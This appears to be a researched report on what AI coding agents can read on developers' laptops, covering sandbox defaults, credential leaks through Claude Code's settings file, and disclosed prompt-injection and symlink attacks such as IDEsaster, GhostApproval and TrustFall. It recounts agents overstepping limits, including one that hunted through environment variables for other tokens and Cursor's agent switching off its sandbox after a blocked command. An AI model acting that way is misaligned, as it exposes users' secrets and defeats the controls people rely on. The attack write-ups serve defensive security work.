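# Governing trust in coding agents that can read a developer's machine

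## What a coding agent can read, and where that material goes

A coding agent is a language model joined to software that lets it read files, run commands and edit code with little supervision. A developer types a request in ordinary English, such as "fix the failing test", and the agent works through the project until it has a result. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Cursor are among the best known. All of them can run on the developer's own laptop, alongside everything else stored there. Developers, toolmakers, security firms and lawmakers disagree about who should decide what such a program may read and who should check it. Much of that disagreement depends on fairly mundane facts about files, user accounts and default settings.

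### The model and the harness

A language model takes in text and produces text, usually on the vendor's servers, and cannot open a file itself. The harness is the program around the model that gives it tools, applies permission rules and keeps the session log. To read a file, the model produces a short structured request called a tool call. The harness carries out the request on the laptop and returns the contents as text, and the model then produces its next request. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides this cycle into three phases (gathering context, taking action and verifying results) that repeat until the task is complete. One task can chain dozens of tool calls.

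A list of an agent's built-in tools gives a poor idea of what the agent can reach. Some tools do one narrow thing, such as opening a file or fetching a web page, but the shell tool can run anything the developer could type into a terminal, such as commands to start a program, copy a folder, or log in to a server. According to the same Anthropic guide, Claude can do whatever the user can do from the command line.

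A coding agent can read a developer's files because, when a program tries to open a file, the operating system mainly checks which user account the program runs under, not what the program is for. A harness that a developer starts from a terminal runs under the developer's account, so it passes the checks that the developer would pass. Heaton (2026) writes in *Your AI coding agent can read everything you can*, a consultant's briefing, that the agent "runs as you". David Wiesen, an engineer at OpenAI, makes the same point in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, where he writes that Codex by default has the permissions of a real user and can do everything that user can do.

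Few people worry about text editors and music players, though these also run under the user's account. Heaton says a coding agent is different because it also reads things other people wrote, and those things can change what it does next. One could add that nobody knows in advance which files an agent will open, since the model chooses them as it goes.

Under the principle of least privilege, an old rule in computer security, a program should have only the access its task needs. An agent fixing a date-formatting test needs only a few source files and a way to run the test, but by default it can usually also read the key to the company's production server if the developer's account can.

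### What a developer's laptop holds

A coding agent can read the source code on a developer's machine, which is often confidential and often comes from several employers or clients. It can also read the .env files stored with the code, small text files that hold the passwords and keys a project needs to run. Developers normally leave these files out of the shared copy of the project to keep them secret, so the laptop may hold the only readable copy outside the production system.

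A credential is a password, key or token that lets its holder act as a person or a program on some system, and a working laptop holds many of them. SSH keys, which are stored in a hidden folder in the user's home directory, give access to remote servers and code repositories. Cloud credentials give control over rented computers, databases and storage. Other tokens let the holder publish software packages under the developer's name. Some credentials are kept outside the project's files in environment variables, which are values the operating system passes to each program when it starts. A program that the agent launches normally receives them too.

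A coding agent can also read browser data, including history, saved passwords and the cookies that keep a person logged in to websites. Browsers encrypt part of this data, so an agent that can open a file cannot always use its contents. The agent can also read stored transcripts of earlier agent sessions, which contain the user's requests, the agent's messages, its tool calls and their results.

In a test by the security company Forever Security, an automated sweep of the company's own machine collected SSH keys, .env files and package-publishing tokens and sent them out, according to Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026). The sweep used a flaw in the web browsers built into coding tools, not an agent's own file reading, but any program under the same account could have opened those files.

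Ordinary file permissions do little to limit what a coding agent can read. On Linux, Claude Code keeps its own login keys in a file that only the owner's account may read, according to Anthropic's security documentation. That setting keeps out other users of the machine but not programs running as the owner.

### What the makers allow by default

Permission prompts and sandboxes can narrow the access an agent inherits. A permission prompt lets the user approve or reject an action before the agent takes it. A sandbox uses the operating system to limit what a running process may read, write or contact. Prompts and permission rules rely on the text of a command before it runs, while a sandbox restricts the command as it runs, so its limits hold even when the command does more than its name suggests.

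Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, according to Anthropic's documentation in October 2026. Turning it on restricts writing and network connections fairly firmly, but restricts reading only loosely. Sandboxed commands can still read the entire computer except for certain denied directories, and Anthropic warns that this includes credential files. The sandbox has no built-in list of credentials to deny, so it protects only the files and variables that someone has listed.

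The boundary also covers only shell commands. Claude's built-in Read tool, which opens files directly, works outside it. So do hooks, which are scripts that run at set points in a session, and local MCP servers, which are helper programs that give an agent extra tools through the Model Context Protocol. Barring sandboxed commands from a folder does not restrict the Read tool, which follows separate permission rules, so a developer could reasonably but wrongly assume that the folder was closed to the agent.

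With the sandbox off, what Claude Code can read depends mainly on the permission mode. In Manual mode, it shows a prompt before its file tools read anything outside the folder where the developer started it. In recent versions, however, terminal sessions and sessions in Microsoft's VS Code editor start in auto mode, in which a separate model, called an automated reviewer, checks most actions in the background and blocks those it judges risky. Anthropic describes this reviewer as a control on each action rather than an isolation boundary.

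Codex has stricter defaults. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes a boundary that applies from the start and also covers the package managers and test runners the agent launches. Unless the user changes the settings, Codex can write only in its workspace (the folder it is working on, plus temporary folders) and has no network access. Course slides from UT Austin list the same defaults for a fresh installation.

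In its default mode, Codex can read files "almost anywhere", according to Wiesen. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* can mislead on this point, because it describes a sandbox that limits what Codex can touch, "typically to the current workspace", and a developer might well take "touch" to include reading. OpenAI's *Permissions* is consistent with Wiesen's account, since it describes confining reads to the workspace as something the user sets up with a custom profile. On Windows, Wiesen's team had to do extra work to allow such broad reading. Their design runs the agent's commands under separate Windows accounts, which normally cannot read another account's personal folder, so the installer grants them read access to the real user's folder.

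Side by side, the limits that the operating system enforces look like this:

| | Claude Code, default (sandbox off) | Claude Code, sandbox on | Codex, default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files that commands can read | Whatever the user's account can read | The whole computer, except certain denied directories | Almost anything the user's account can read |
| Folders that commands can change | Whatever the user's account can change | The project folder, folders the user adds, a temporary folder | The workspace and temporary folders |
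| Network | Open | Closed to each new host until the user or the automated reviewer approves it | Closed until the user allows it |

There is a practical reason to give a coding agent broad read access. Compilers, shared libraries and settings files are scattered across the disk, and a build that cannot read them fails in ways that are tedious to trace. OpenAI's example of a confined profile therefore has to restore access to a minimal set of system folders. This argument supports access to program folders, but it is a weaker defence of default access to SSH keys, which most test fixes do not need.

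Security tests suggest that Cursor and GitHub Copilot have the same inherited access as Claude Code and Codex, but they don't show what either product lets an agent read without approval under its normal settings. Forever Security got Cursor's agent to run a command hidden in a web page after a single keypress from the user. When Cursor's sandbox blocked the command, the agent switched the sandbox off and tried again. Help Net Security reports that a real attacker could have launched any program with the developer's full privileges, though the attack did not work every time, and that Cursor patched the flaw on October 1, 2026. In a separate test by the security company Adversa AI, Copilot's command-line version read a file of production secrets while running in a mode that does not ask for approval.

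### One request, step by step

Suppose a developer opens Claude Code in the folder of a small online shop and types "fix the failing test". According to Anthropic's guide, Claude Code would run the tests, read the error, search for the relevant files, read and edit them, and run the tests again.

The model works from a context window, the text it can take into account at one time. At the start of a session, the harness fills part of this window with system instructions, the project's standing instructions (a file called CLAUDE.md) and the opening portion of a file of notes that Claude has saved from earlier sessions. The developer's request joins these before the agent takes its first step.

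The harness then runs the test suite as an ordinary program under the developer's account. The shop's code reads a password from the .env file to connect to its database. The password has not reached the model, because the program holds it in its own memory and only what the program prints goes back to the model.

The agent then reads the error output, which is usually harmless and gives the name of a test, an expected value and a line number. But failing programs often print their settings, and if the message includes the full database address with the password inside it, the password enters the context too. This can happen when the agent has only run a test the developer asked for, without opening any secret file.

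To find the fault, the model requests a search for the name of the broken function. The search returns matching lines from a dozen files, and the model then reads three or four of those files in full. If the failure looks like a configuration problem, it may well request the .env file, as a human colleague probably would. Finally, the harness saves a snapshot of the file it is about to change, makes the edit and reruns the tests, and the new output enters the context.

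Everything in the agent's context is sent to the model, which runs on a server. Anthropic states that the user's prompts and the files Claude reads go to its own servers, or to another provider the user has configured, with or without a sandbox. A sandbox that blocks a command's internet access does not block this traffic, because the agent needs it to work. Files the agent could have opened but did not, in this case nearly the whole disk, stay on the developer's machine.

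A second copy stays on the laptop. Claude Code writes each message, tool call and result to a plain text file in the user's home directory so that the developer can resume or rewind the session. Anthropic says that the transcripts are not encrypted, that only the operating system's file permissions protect them, and that if a tool reads a .env file or a command prints a credential, that value goes into the transcript. By default, Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days, but those from sessions started or last continued in Claude's desktop app generally stay until the user sets a limit. In the example, a password that was in one file on the laptop in the morning is in two by evening, and the vendor has a third copy. Other programs running under the account, including later agents, can read the transcript folder, which would also be useful to an intruder.

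### What the vendor keeps

How long the vendor keeps its copy depends on the type of account. As of May 2026, Anthropic's *Data usage* listed a standard retention period of 30 days for business customers and for individual subscribers who do not let the company train models on their data, and five years for individuals who do. According to Anthropic's privacy documentation, the data that may be used for training includes "the entire related conversation" but excludes raw content from connected services and MCP servers. In a coding session, that plausibly includes the files the agent opened, although the wording does not mention them.

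Some enterprise customers can arrange for Anthropic to keep nothing after a session. But if a session is flagged for a policy violation, Anthropic may still keep its inputs and outputs for up to two years, and Anthropic's Fable models require retention by default.

Users can also send more than they realise. The feedback command sends Anthropic the full conversation, including code, and Anthropic keeps it for five years. A separate survey sometimes asks permission to upload the transcript. If the user agrees, the software removes keys and tokens that match known patterns but uploads source code and file contents unchanged, and Anthropic keeps them for up to six months. Routine usage statistics contain no code or file paths. All of this is Anthropic's own account, and a developer cannot directly confirm from the laptop what happens on its servers.

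Anthropic and OpenAI also offer versions of their coding agents that run on the vendor's machines, in a container or virtual machine that holds a copy of the project. An agent there cannot reach the developer's SSH keys or browser data, but the vendor's machine holds the whole project from the start, rather than only the files the agent opens.

### Why reading alone matters

Reading changes nothing on the disk, so by default Codex restricts writing and network access but leaves reading mostly open. Claude Code's sandbox does much the same when it is on. But restoring a backup can't make a leaked secret private again. The danger is exfiltration, which means sending private data to a place its owner did not approve. This requires only that the agent has read the data and has some way to send it out.

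An agent can leak data through actions that look like ordinary work. Developers' tools routinely fetch web pages, download packages, push changes to shared repositories and post bug reports, and any of these actions can carry a few dozen extra characters. Someone who inspected only the final action would often see nothing wrong, because the harm depends on a file the agent opened twenty steps earlier. Anthropic acknowledges that any of its isolation options that allow outgoing network traffic can still leak data the agent can read.

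The risk of exfiltration is the best argument for the Codex default of no network access, and it is the reason Wiesen gives. The default blocks the most direct route but leaves others. A user may approve network access so that the agent can install a package, and MCP servers and connected apps have their own controls outside the sandbox profile. A secret that the agent copies into a source file, perhaps by mistake, leaves the laptop when the developer next shares the code.

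Mistakes are one cause, and the other is prompt injection, which is text in a file, web page or tool result that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction. This can happen because the user's request and the material the agent reads both arrive as text in the same context window, and the model has to work out which parts carry the user's authority. It usually gets this right, but an attacker who can add text to a project's documentation or a web page needs it to fail only once.

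The Adversa AI test of Copilot's command-line tool combined all of these elements. The tool read a single web page containing hidden instructions, treated them as its own plan, and opened a file of production passwords and keys. The contents reached the testers' server 28 seconds later, and nothing on the screen indicated that a file had left the machine. These figures come from Adversa, which sells security services for AI systems. Results varied widely by model. One carried out the attack in half of the attempts, while two others refused it. Heaton notes that when Copilot selects the model automatically, the user neither chooses nor sees which one is handling the session.

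## How read access has led to leaks and break-ins

Adversa AI staged its attack on Copilot, so no company lost a password in it. Other leaks have happened to developers during ordinary work, and press coverage often lists them alongside staged attacks without saying which is which. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) sorted 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. They classed 158 as incidents with confirmed harm. The other 132, a little under half, were 49 exploits, in which someone demonstrated a way to attack, and 83 weaknesses, meaning flaws with no demonstrated effect.

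Among the incidents and exploits, 44% involved agents overwriting files, 39% involved deletion and 17% involved leaked secrets, such as API keys (which let a program use an online service), .env files and SSH keys. These leaks and others on record have four main causes: an agent accesses more than its task needs, the tool saves a secret where other people can find it, hostile text misleads the agent, or malicious software already on the laptop searches for secrets.

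### Overreach and mistakes by the agent

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes several cases from the company's internal log of agent misbehavior. One agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster. Another misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository. A third tried to run migrations, which change a database's structure, on a production database.

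In the log entry most relevant to read access, an agent partway through a task got a routine authentication error, meaning that a service had refused its credentials. Instead of asking the user what to do, it searched systematically through environment variables and configuration files for other API tokens. Anthropic objects that such tokens might have been meant for a different task. The developer's account could open all of those files, and each step would have looked much like ordinary debugging.

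In another case, an agent wrote a command to post a script on GitHub Gist, a code-sharing site, to get help with it. Anthropic classes this as exfiltration because the user might have considered the script confidential.

Anthropic says an agent might take a dangerous action because it is overeager, makes an honest mistake about what the action will affect, falls for a prompt injection, or runs on a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not then see misaligned models in practice, and it attributed the token upload, the deleted branches and the attempted migrations to overeagerness. These admissions are fairly credible because they concern the company's own product. But they appear in a post introducing auto mode, a feature built to block such actions, so Anthropic also had a reason to choose examples that the feature handles well.

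A longer case comes from NordLayer, which sells a monitor called AI Scout. According to TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'*, a quality assurance engineer asked a coding agent to examine proposed software changes. The project's written instructions pointed the agent to an access token for GitLab, a code-hosting service, in an environment configuration file. The same file held production passwords, a token for an internal human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service. The agent needed one line but read the whole file in ten sessions over three weeks, and each time the full contents went to an external AI service.

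The agent later worked in a fresh copy of the project that had no such file. It then retrieved every environment variable on the computer, which exposed more passwords. It wrote, "I leaked secrets into this session's tool output", and recommended replacing them.

Only the last step was clearly overreach. In the first ten sessions the agent did roughly what the project's instructions told it to do, and the people who had put unrelated passwords in one file share the blame. The extent of the harm is also debatable. The passwords went to an AI provider rather than a thief, and TechRadar reports no misuse of them. The report does not name the company or the agent, and NordLayer found the case with a product it sells, so outsiders cannot easily check the account.

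In NordLayer's other case, an employee's agent apparently could not open the company's internal documentation in Confluence through its MCP connection. The employee asked whether a new API token would work instead, and the agent confirmed that it did. The employee suggested this workaround, though TechRadar presents the case as an agent bypassing restrictions. The company had closed the MCP route, but anyone who could create a token could still reach the pages.

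Other users have reported similar problems. Zhong and colleagues found 50 reports in which the model understood the task but went beyond its scope. In one, a user asked an agent to find a file in the project, and it searched the entire home directory. Written instructions gave little protection. In 38 reports the model ignored them, and in 28 they were lost from the context window when the harness condensed a long session. Blocking the file-reading tool often failed too, because the agent could read the same file with a shell command.

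### Secrets that the tool saved

Harnesses have also exposed private material. xAI's Grok Build uploaded developers' entire code repositories to cloud storage, according to Sonar's *Your secrets are leaking to AI coding agents*. The leak researchers have measured most closely came from Claude Code's permission prompts.

When Claude Code asks to run a shell command, the developer can choose "Yes, and don't ask again", which saves a rule allowing the command in a settings file inside the project folder. Some rules are patterns, such as any command beginning with "npm test", while others record the exact command. If an agent has written a database password into a command and the developer approves it this way, Claude Code saves the password as readable text. GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* illustrates this with a dummy access token inside an approved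 web request.

The prompt was meant to keep developers in charge by letting them choose whether to run a command, but their answer also created another copy of the password, which few people would expect.

Claude Code tries to keep the settings file private by adding it to the developer's personal list of files that Git, the standard tool for tracking and sharing code, should ignore. That list stays on one laptop. According to Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub*, the list offers no protection if someone copies the project to another machine, the folder becomes a Git repository later, or the file is already in the project's history. The file can then be shared with the rest of the code.

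Apiiro, which sells application security software, searched public GitHub for the file from November 1 to 3, 2026. It found 104,185 copies in 103,617 repositories, according to iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets*. Of these, 1,122 (about 1.1%) contained at least one real secret. Apiiro counted a key as real if it had a known provider's format, and a password as real if it appeared beside a public server address. An AI reviewer also had to agree that the secret was real, according to Reed (2026) in *SecBlog Weekly 011*.

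Two other security companies, GitGuardian and Lakera, have made their own counts of secrets in the same file. Their totals differ widely, mainly because the companies searched different places and periods:

| Company | Where it looked | What it found | Did the credentials work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apiiro, narrow count | Copies public on GitHub in early November 2026 | 1,379 secrets in 1,122 files | Not tested; one owner confirmed that its key was live |
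| Apiiro, wide count | The same, plus older versions, shared settings files and saved transcripts | 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories | Not tested |
| GitGuardian | Everything uploaded to GitHub from January 2025 to November 7, 2026 | 31,088 credentials in 23,276 repositories | 5,343 worked when GitGuardian detected them |
| Lakera | About 46,500 packages on npm, a public library of JavaScript code | Credentials in 33 files across 30 packages | Live, according to TechTalks |

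Cybernews overstates the effect of the prompt by linking all 2,539 secrets to developers clicking "Yes, and don't ask again". The count also includes secrets found in transcripts and settings files that teams share on purpose.

More than a third of the 1,379 secrets in the narrow count gave direct access to a database. The count also included 43 logins for public servers, some with full administrator rights, and 23 keys for Amazon's cloud service. Most files belonged to individual developers, but Apiiro counted 63 organisations among the owners. One exposed password was the owner's password for the database of a medical records app.

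Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied to Apiiro's findings on Hacker News, a discussion forum. He argued that Claude Code excludes the file from Git when it creates it, so people must have created the exposed copies by hand and uploaded them. The evidence is against this explanation. According to Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026), GitGuardian checked about 3,000 appearances of these secrets and found every one in a rule with the exact form that the permission prompt writes. Apiiro found that in 539 of 1,105 affected repositories, Claude was listed as co-author of a change to the file. The exclusion also fails in well-understood situations, so the file can become public even if nobody made it by hand.

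Cherny said that Claude Code had not historically removed secrets from what it saves, and that Anthropic was looking into prevention. In the meantime, Cherny recommended auto mode and secret scanners, which search code for credentials. When a reader pointed out that auto mode could save such commands too, Cherny agreed. Two popular scanners, gitleaks and TruffleHog, both missed 215 of the 1,122 files. Scanners look mainly for recognisable key formats, and a password typed into a command can be an ordinary word.

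Users had been reporting the problem since August 2025, according to iTnews. Lakera, which belongs to the security company Check Point, published its npm study in April 2026. Lakera's *Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys* credits Kirill Efimov with first spotting the settings file in published packages. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reports that Lakera found the file in 428 packages and that about one in 13 of the files held credentials. Apiiro found a much lower proportion on GitHub, though the samples and methods differ.

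The leak has slowed. GitGuardian's monthly count peaked at 12,535 in April 2026 and fell to 959 in October, and the company says it does not know why. But deleting the settings file from a project does not remove older copies of it. GitGuardian also found 613 secrets in packaged programs on Docker Hub, a public distribution site, and one token appeared in 559 versions of a single package.

All of these secrets were public, and thousands of them worked. But the counts measure only exposure, not how many of the credentials anyone used to break in.

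### Hostile content

The evidence on prompt injection comes mostly from researchers who attack products to report flaws. The broadest set of flaws is IDEsaster, which the security researcher Ari Marzouk disclosed in December 2025 after six months of work. It covers more than 30 flaws in code editors with built-in agents and in add-ons for them, including Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Windsurf and Zed, according to The Hacker News. Twenty-four of the flaws received a CVE number, an identifier in a public catalogue of software flaws.

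The attacks combine three weaknesses. Hostile text first takes over the agent. The agent then uses tools that need no approval, such as the one that edits files in the project. Finally, an ordinary feature of the editor carries out the harmful step. In one version, the agent reads a sensitive file and writes another file that refers to an outside web address. The editor automatically contacts that address and sends the private data with the request. In other versions, the agent changes the editor's settings so that it runs an attacker's program.

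According to Marzouk, editor makers regarded these features as safe because they had existed for years without trouble. During those years a person operated them, but an agent that follows text from strangers can use them without anyone noticing. Marzouk found that every AI code editor tested was open to this kind of attack.

The headline number counts the same method more than once, so it does not represent 30 different discoveries. Cursor, Roo Code and JetBrains Junie each received a separate CVE number for a method that worked against all of them. A CVE number records a flaw whether or not anyone has exploited it, and The Hacker News describes no victims. The makers responded in different ways, and Anthropic dealt with the problems in Claude Code by adding a security warning.

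Other researchers have reached similar results in other ways. Check Point Research's *RCE and API token exfiltration through Claude Code project files* examined settings that are part of a shared project, so anyone allowed to contribute can change them. OpenAI's Codex had a flaw that let a tampered project run commands at startup without asking the user. The browser flaws that Forever Security found are similar.

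Prompt injection was a cause in only 21 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, while in 130 the model simply took a wrong action. Attackers may rarely use the technique, or their victims may not notice it. In 8% of the reports that made clear whether the affected user noticed the harm, the user never did. Security researchers reported these cases, which typically involved credentials leaving the machine silently. The low count is therefore weak evidence that injection is rare, although the many successful demonstrations do not show that it is common either.

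### Malicious packages

Modern programs depend on hundreds of packages written by strangers, and installing one often runs its code immediately. In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a widely used tool for building software. The packages stole 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, according to *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026). The malware also used AI command-line tools already installed on those machines to search for secrets.

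The Nx attack is the clearest case of large-scale theft in this record, but the malicious code could have read the same files without the agents. An agent may have made the search more flexible, since it can follow a general description of what to look for. Ganesan does not say how many of the 2,349 credentials the AI tools found, and traces the theft to tokens and keys that any program on the machine could read.

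The Shai-Hulud worm, which appeared in September 2025 and continued into 2026, shows that such thefts can happen without agents. It searched victims' files for secrets using TruffleHog, a scanner that security teams use to find their own leaks. It stole npm and GitHub tokens and used them to insert itself into packages that the victims maintained, so each infected developer could infect others.

Coding agents can make malicious packages more dangerous because they install packages and run builds as part of their normal work. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent that runs a routine build on a project containing a malicious package. The build reads the user's SSH key and changes the terminal's settings. A permission prompt would have shown the developer only the harmless-looking build command, and the agent would have had no more information than the developer.

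### Four failures that recur

Ganesan, an independent researcher, identifies four classes of failure from five cases, including Nx and Shai-Hulud. The most basic is the "ambient bearer secret", a credential that every program on the machine can access and that anyone who holds it can use from anywhere. Agent tools commonly use long-lived keys of this kind. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, in which 53% relied on fixed keys or personal tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard that can issue limited tokens that expire.

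A stolen or misused credential does more damage when it gives more access than the agent needs. In a 2025 case, a malicious bug report in a public repository caused an agent to read private repositories and publish their contents. The agent could do this because one token covered every repository the user could reach. Similarly, the file in NordLayer's case held a token the agent needed alongside passwords it did not need.

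The remaining classes concern control and responsibility. Safeguards that run inside an agent can fail when malicious text takes it over, because that text may also get the agent to change its own safety settings. Services often cannot distinguish an agent's actions from those of the person whose credential it uses. If the agent in Anthropic's log had found and used a colleague's token, the service would probably have recorded its actions as the colleague's.

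These classes explain the credential thefts well, but Ganesan chose the five cases to illustrate different mechanisms and uses them to argue for a new way of storing agents' keys. So it is unsurprising that all four classes concern credentials. Keys that nobody can copy would have made most of the leaked secrets in this record useless to a thief, but they would not protect a confidential script on a public website or source code sent to the wrong company.

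### What the counts cannot show

None of these figures gives the risk of an ordinary session, because nobody knows how many sessions passed without harm. The 290 reports include 97 about Claude Code, 61 about Codex, 37 about Cursor and 28 about Copilot. These counts don't show that Claude Code is the most dangerous, since popular products attract more complaints. Also, 205 of the reports came from GitHub's issue pages, where some products' users are probably more active than others'.

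The reports are also a poor guide to leaks. Where the user's awareness was known, 83% of users noticed the harm immediately, but people notice a missing folder much sooner than a copied password. People don't report leaks they never discover, and a company that does discover one has good reasons to keep quiet. The reports may also overstate how often agents cause harm overall, because people are more likely to write about a wiped disk than about a session where nothing went wrong. Zhong and colleagues used an AI agent to help label the reports, though they labelled the first 100 by hand and reviewed the agent's output.

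GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, found that about 3.2% of commits (saved sets of changes) made with Claude Code leaked a secret, roughly twice the rate for GitHub as a whole, according to TechRadar's *Over 29 million secrets were leaked on GitHub in 2025*. The agent may not explain the difference, because people who use agents may be less experienced or may start more new projects, where passwords tend to get written into the code. The figure covers only public code and does not separate secrets the agent added from those the developer added.

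The settings-file leak is small compared with the leaks on public GitHub, where developers exposed about 29 million new secrets in 2025 alone. GitGuardian's 31,088 credentials accumulated over 22 months. People were also leaking passwords on GitHub long before coding agents existed. A better estimate of the risk that agents add would need a full list of incidents and the number of sessions they were drawn from. Anthropic has published selected examples from its log, but not the total number of incidents or sessions.

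## The view that the developer should decide

Someone has to decide what each coding agent may do, even though nobody knows how often these agents cause harm. The obvious choice is the person who started the agent, and the makers of coding agents largely build their products on that assumption. Anthropic tells users that Claude Code has only the permissions they grant it and that they are responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands before approving them.

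### The case for the person at the keyboard

On this view, an agent is one more program the developer has chosen to run, and the developer should be able to give it as much access as the work requires. The developer usually owns the laptop or answers to an employer for what happens on it, and can already run any program there. A rule that kept the agent away from a file would not stop the developer from opening that file and pasting its contents into the conversation.

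The developer also knows things that aren't in the files. Deleting a database is routine if the developer created it that morning for a test, but disastrous if customers depend on it. In a case from Anthropic's log, an agent tried to post a script online, and only the user could have said whether it was confidential.

A blocked action also delays the developer, while whoever wrote the blocking rule loses nothing and so has little reason to keep it narrow. Developers can respond to excessive caution by switching off approvals, which both Claude Code and Codex allow. Alpert (2025), in *I don’t want AI agents controlling my laptop*, is unnerved by people who do this, but admits to usually approving prompts and understands the temptation to skip them.

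This view gives the developer a good deal of responsibility in return. Product Talk's *How to Use Claude Code Safely*, a guide for non-technical users, advises readers to treat each permission request as "your checkpoint", to refuse when unsure, and never to let Claude do anything on their machine that they don't understand. Few professional developers could follow that last rule strictly, since a single build command may run thousands of lines of code written by strangers. Still, an approval is of little use if the developer does not know what it covers.

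### Prompts, saved rules and folder trust

In Claude Code's Manual mode, a permission prompt shows the proposed command with a short description. According to Anthropic, the developer can typically approve the command once, approve it and stop further prompts for similar commands, or refuse it. If the developer adds a comment when refusing, the agent takes the correction and continues working.

These prompts give the developer more control over what the agent changes than over what it reads. The agent needs approval to read outside the project with its file tools, but it can run a built-in set of read-only shell commands without approval, including some that print a file's contents. Anthropic acknowledges that these commands have broader read access and suggests sandbox rules to narrow it.

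In Claude Code, choosing "don't ask again" saves a rule that applies to every later session in the same repository. The option appears only when the permission prompt can show everything the rule would allow. A rule that forbids an upload can still fail to block the same upload when the command is written differently. Anthropic warns users not to treat such a rule as a security boundary.

Folder trust lets a user declare once that a project folder is safe, after which the tool relaxes its checks there. It exists because projects carry their own settings for coding agents, and a stranger may have written them. Until the developer accepts, Claude Code ignores any permissions the project's settings would grant but obeys any restrictions. Acceptance covers the whole Git repository, except any repositories nested inside it. According to Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.218 Major Updates* (2026),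 the trust dialog has shown the name of the repository's top folder since July 2026, so a developer who starts in a subfolder can see how far the trust extends.

### GhostApproval and the wrong file name

A developer who reads every prompt can still approve the wrong thing. *GhostApproval*, which the cloud security company Wiz released on July 8, 2026, describes an attack that uses symbolic links, a feature that makes one file name lead to a different file elsewhere on the disk. A file in Wiz's test project looked like ordinary settings but led to a sensitive file in the developer's home folder. When the project's instructions prompted the agent to edit the settings, it changed the sensitive file instead. An attacker could use this to log in to the machine without a password, or to run code the next time the developer opened a terminal. The Hacker News reports no sign that anyone has used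 the technique in a real attack.

Wiz found some version of the flaw in all six assistants it tested:

| Tool | What the developer saw | The maker's response |
|---|---|---|
| Google Antigravity | A prompt with the harmless file's name | Fixed on May 22, 2026 |
| Amazon Q Developer | An undo button, after the write | Fixed on May 27, 2026 |
| Cursor | A prompt with the harmless file's name | Fixed in version 3.0, June 2026 |
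| Claude Code | A prompt with the harmless file's name | Report rejected, though later versions warn the user |
| Augment | Nothing | Receipt acknowledged; no fix by July 8, 2026 |
| Windsurf | Accept and reject buttons, after the write | Receipt acknowledged; no fix by July 8, 2026 |

Claude Code's model had identified the link and its real target in its reasoning, but the prompt left that information out. Augment also read a file of dummy cloud credentials outside the project, again without asking, and reported in the chat that it had found a key.

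Anthropic replied to Wiz within a day that the case "falls outside our current threat model", meaning it was not among the attacks Claude Code should stop. The user had confirmed trust in the folder at the start of the session and then approved the edit. On this reasoning, the developer made two free decisions and is responsible for the result. Wiz accepts that the position is coherent, but replies that informed consent requires accurate information and that a developer who sees the wrong destination cannot make a meaningful decision.

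The two companies also differ over dates. Anthropic later told Wiz that a warning about links had shipped in version 2.1.32 on February 5, nine days before the report arrived. But Wiz lists the later version 2.1.42 as affected, so the warning may not have covered this case. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* dates the change to around the time Wiz revealed its findings.

Anthropic did not accept Wiz's report as a vulnerability, but it has since gone beyond a warning and now blocks the behaviour Wiz described. As of the end of October 2026, according to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's editing tools refuse to write to a path that is itself a link. A write can still pass through a linked folder or a shell command, but if it would land outside the project, auto mode normally asks the developer and shows the real destination.

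Other researchers found the same weakness independently. In May 2026 Adversa AI published a similar attack, SymJack, and concluded that it turned human approval "into theater". According to The Hacker News, SymJack worked against six agents, including GitHub Copilot and xAI's Grok Build. Cursor's advisory credits a third team, Cato AI Labs. Since several teams found the same fault in competing products, a shared design habit is a better explanation than one company's mistake.

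### TrustFall and the default yes

GhostApproval involved a prompt about one edit, while Adversa AI's *TrustFall*, from May 2026, concerns folder trust. A project can define its own MCP servers, which are helper programs. In the command-line versions of Claude Code, Gemini, Cursor and Copilot, a malicious project could approve its own helpers in advance. The helpers started as soon as the developer accepted folder trust, with access to everything the developer's account could reach. All four dialogs defaulted to "yes", so pressing Enter once was enough. The helpers ran before the model had done anything, so there was no tool call to trigger a later permission prompt.

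The dialogs differed in how much they disclosed. Gemini's listed the helpers by name and Cursor's gave a general warning about MCP, while Claude Code's and Copilot's mentioned neither. An older Claude Code dialog had warned that the project's MCP file could run code, and had let the user trust the folder with the helpers switched off. Version 2.1 replaced it with a general question about whether the user had created or trusted the project, and a statement that Claude Code could "read, edit, and execute files here". A helper program could also open files outside the project folder, including SSH keys and the source code of other projects.

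Anthropic declined this report too. It holds that a user who accepts the dialog consents to the project's entire configuration. In October 2025 it had fixed a flaw that let helpers start before the dialog appeared, because that crossed the boundary it had set. Anthropic therefore treated the same program, with the same access, as a vulnerability only if it ran before the user accepted the dialog.

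Adversa AI questions whether the dialog tells users enough to make an informed decision, but does not dispute where Anthropic sets the trust boundary. It also objects that Claude Code is inconsistent. Claude Code shows a red warning, with "No, exit" as the default, when a project tries to switch off permission prompts, but no extra warning when a project starts its own programs. Anthropic replied that the two settings operate on different surfaces and that the red warning is an additional layer of defence. Google, Cursor and GitHub have no comparable replies on record because Adversa AI saw the problem as an industry-wide convention and decided that reporting it to each maker separately no longer made sense.

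Because Anthropic classed the behaviour as intended, its users could not expect a patch. Anthropic did improve the dialog, which by October 2026 listed the permission rules and extra folders that a project would grant. This covers one of the three settings Adversa AI had criticised. Anthropic's description of the list does not mention MCP servers.

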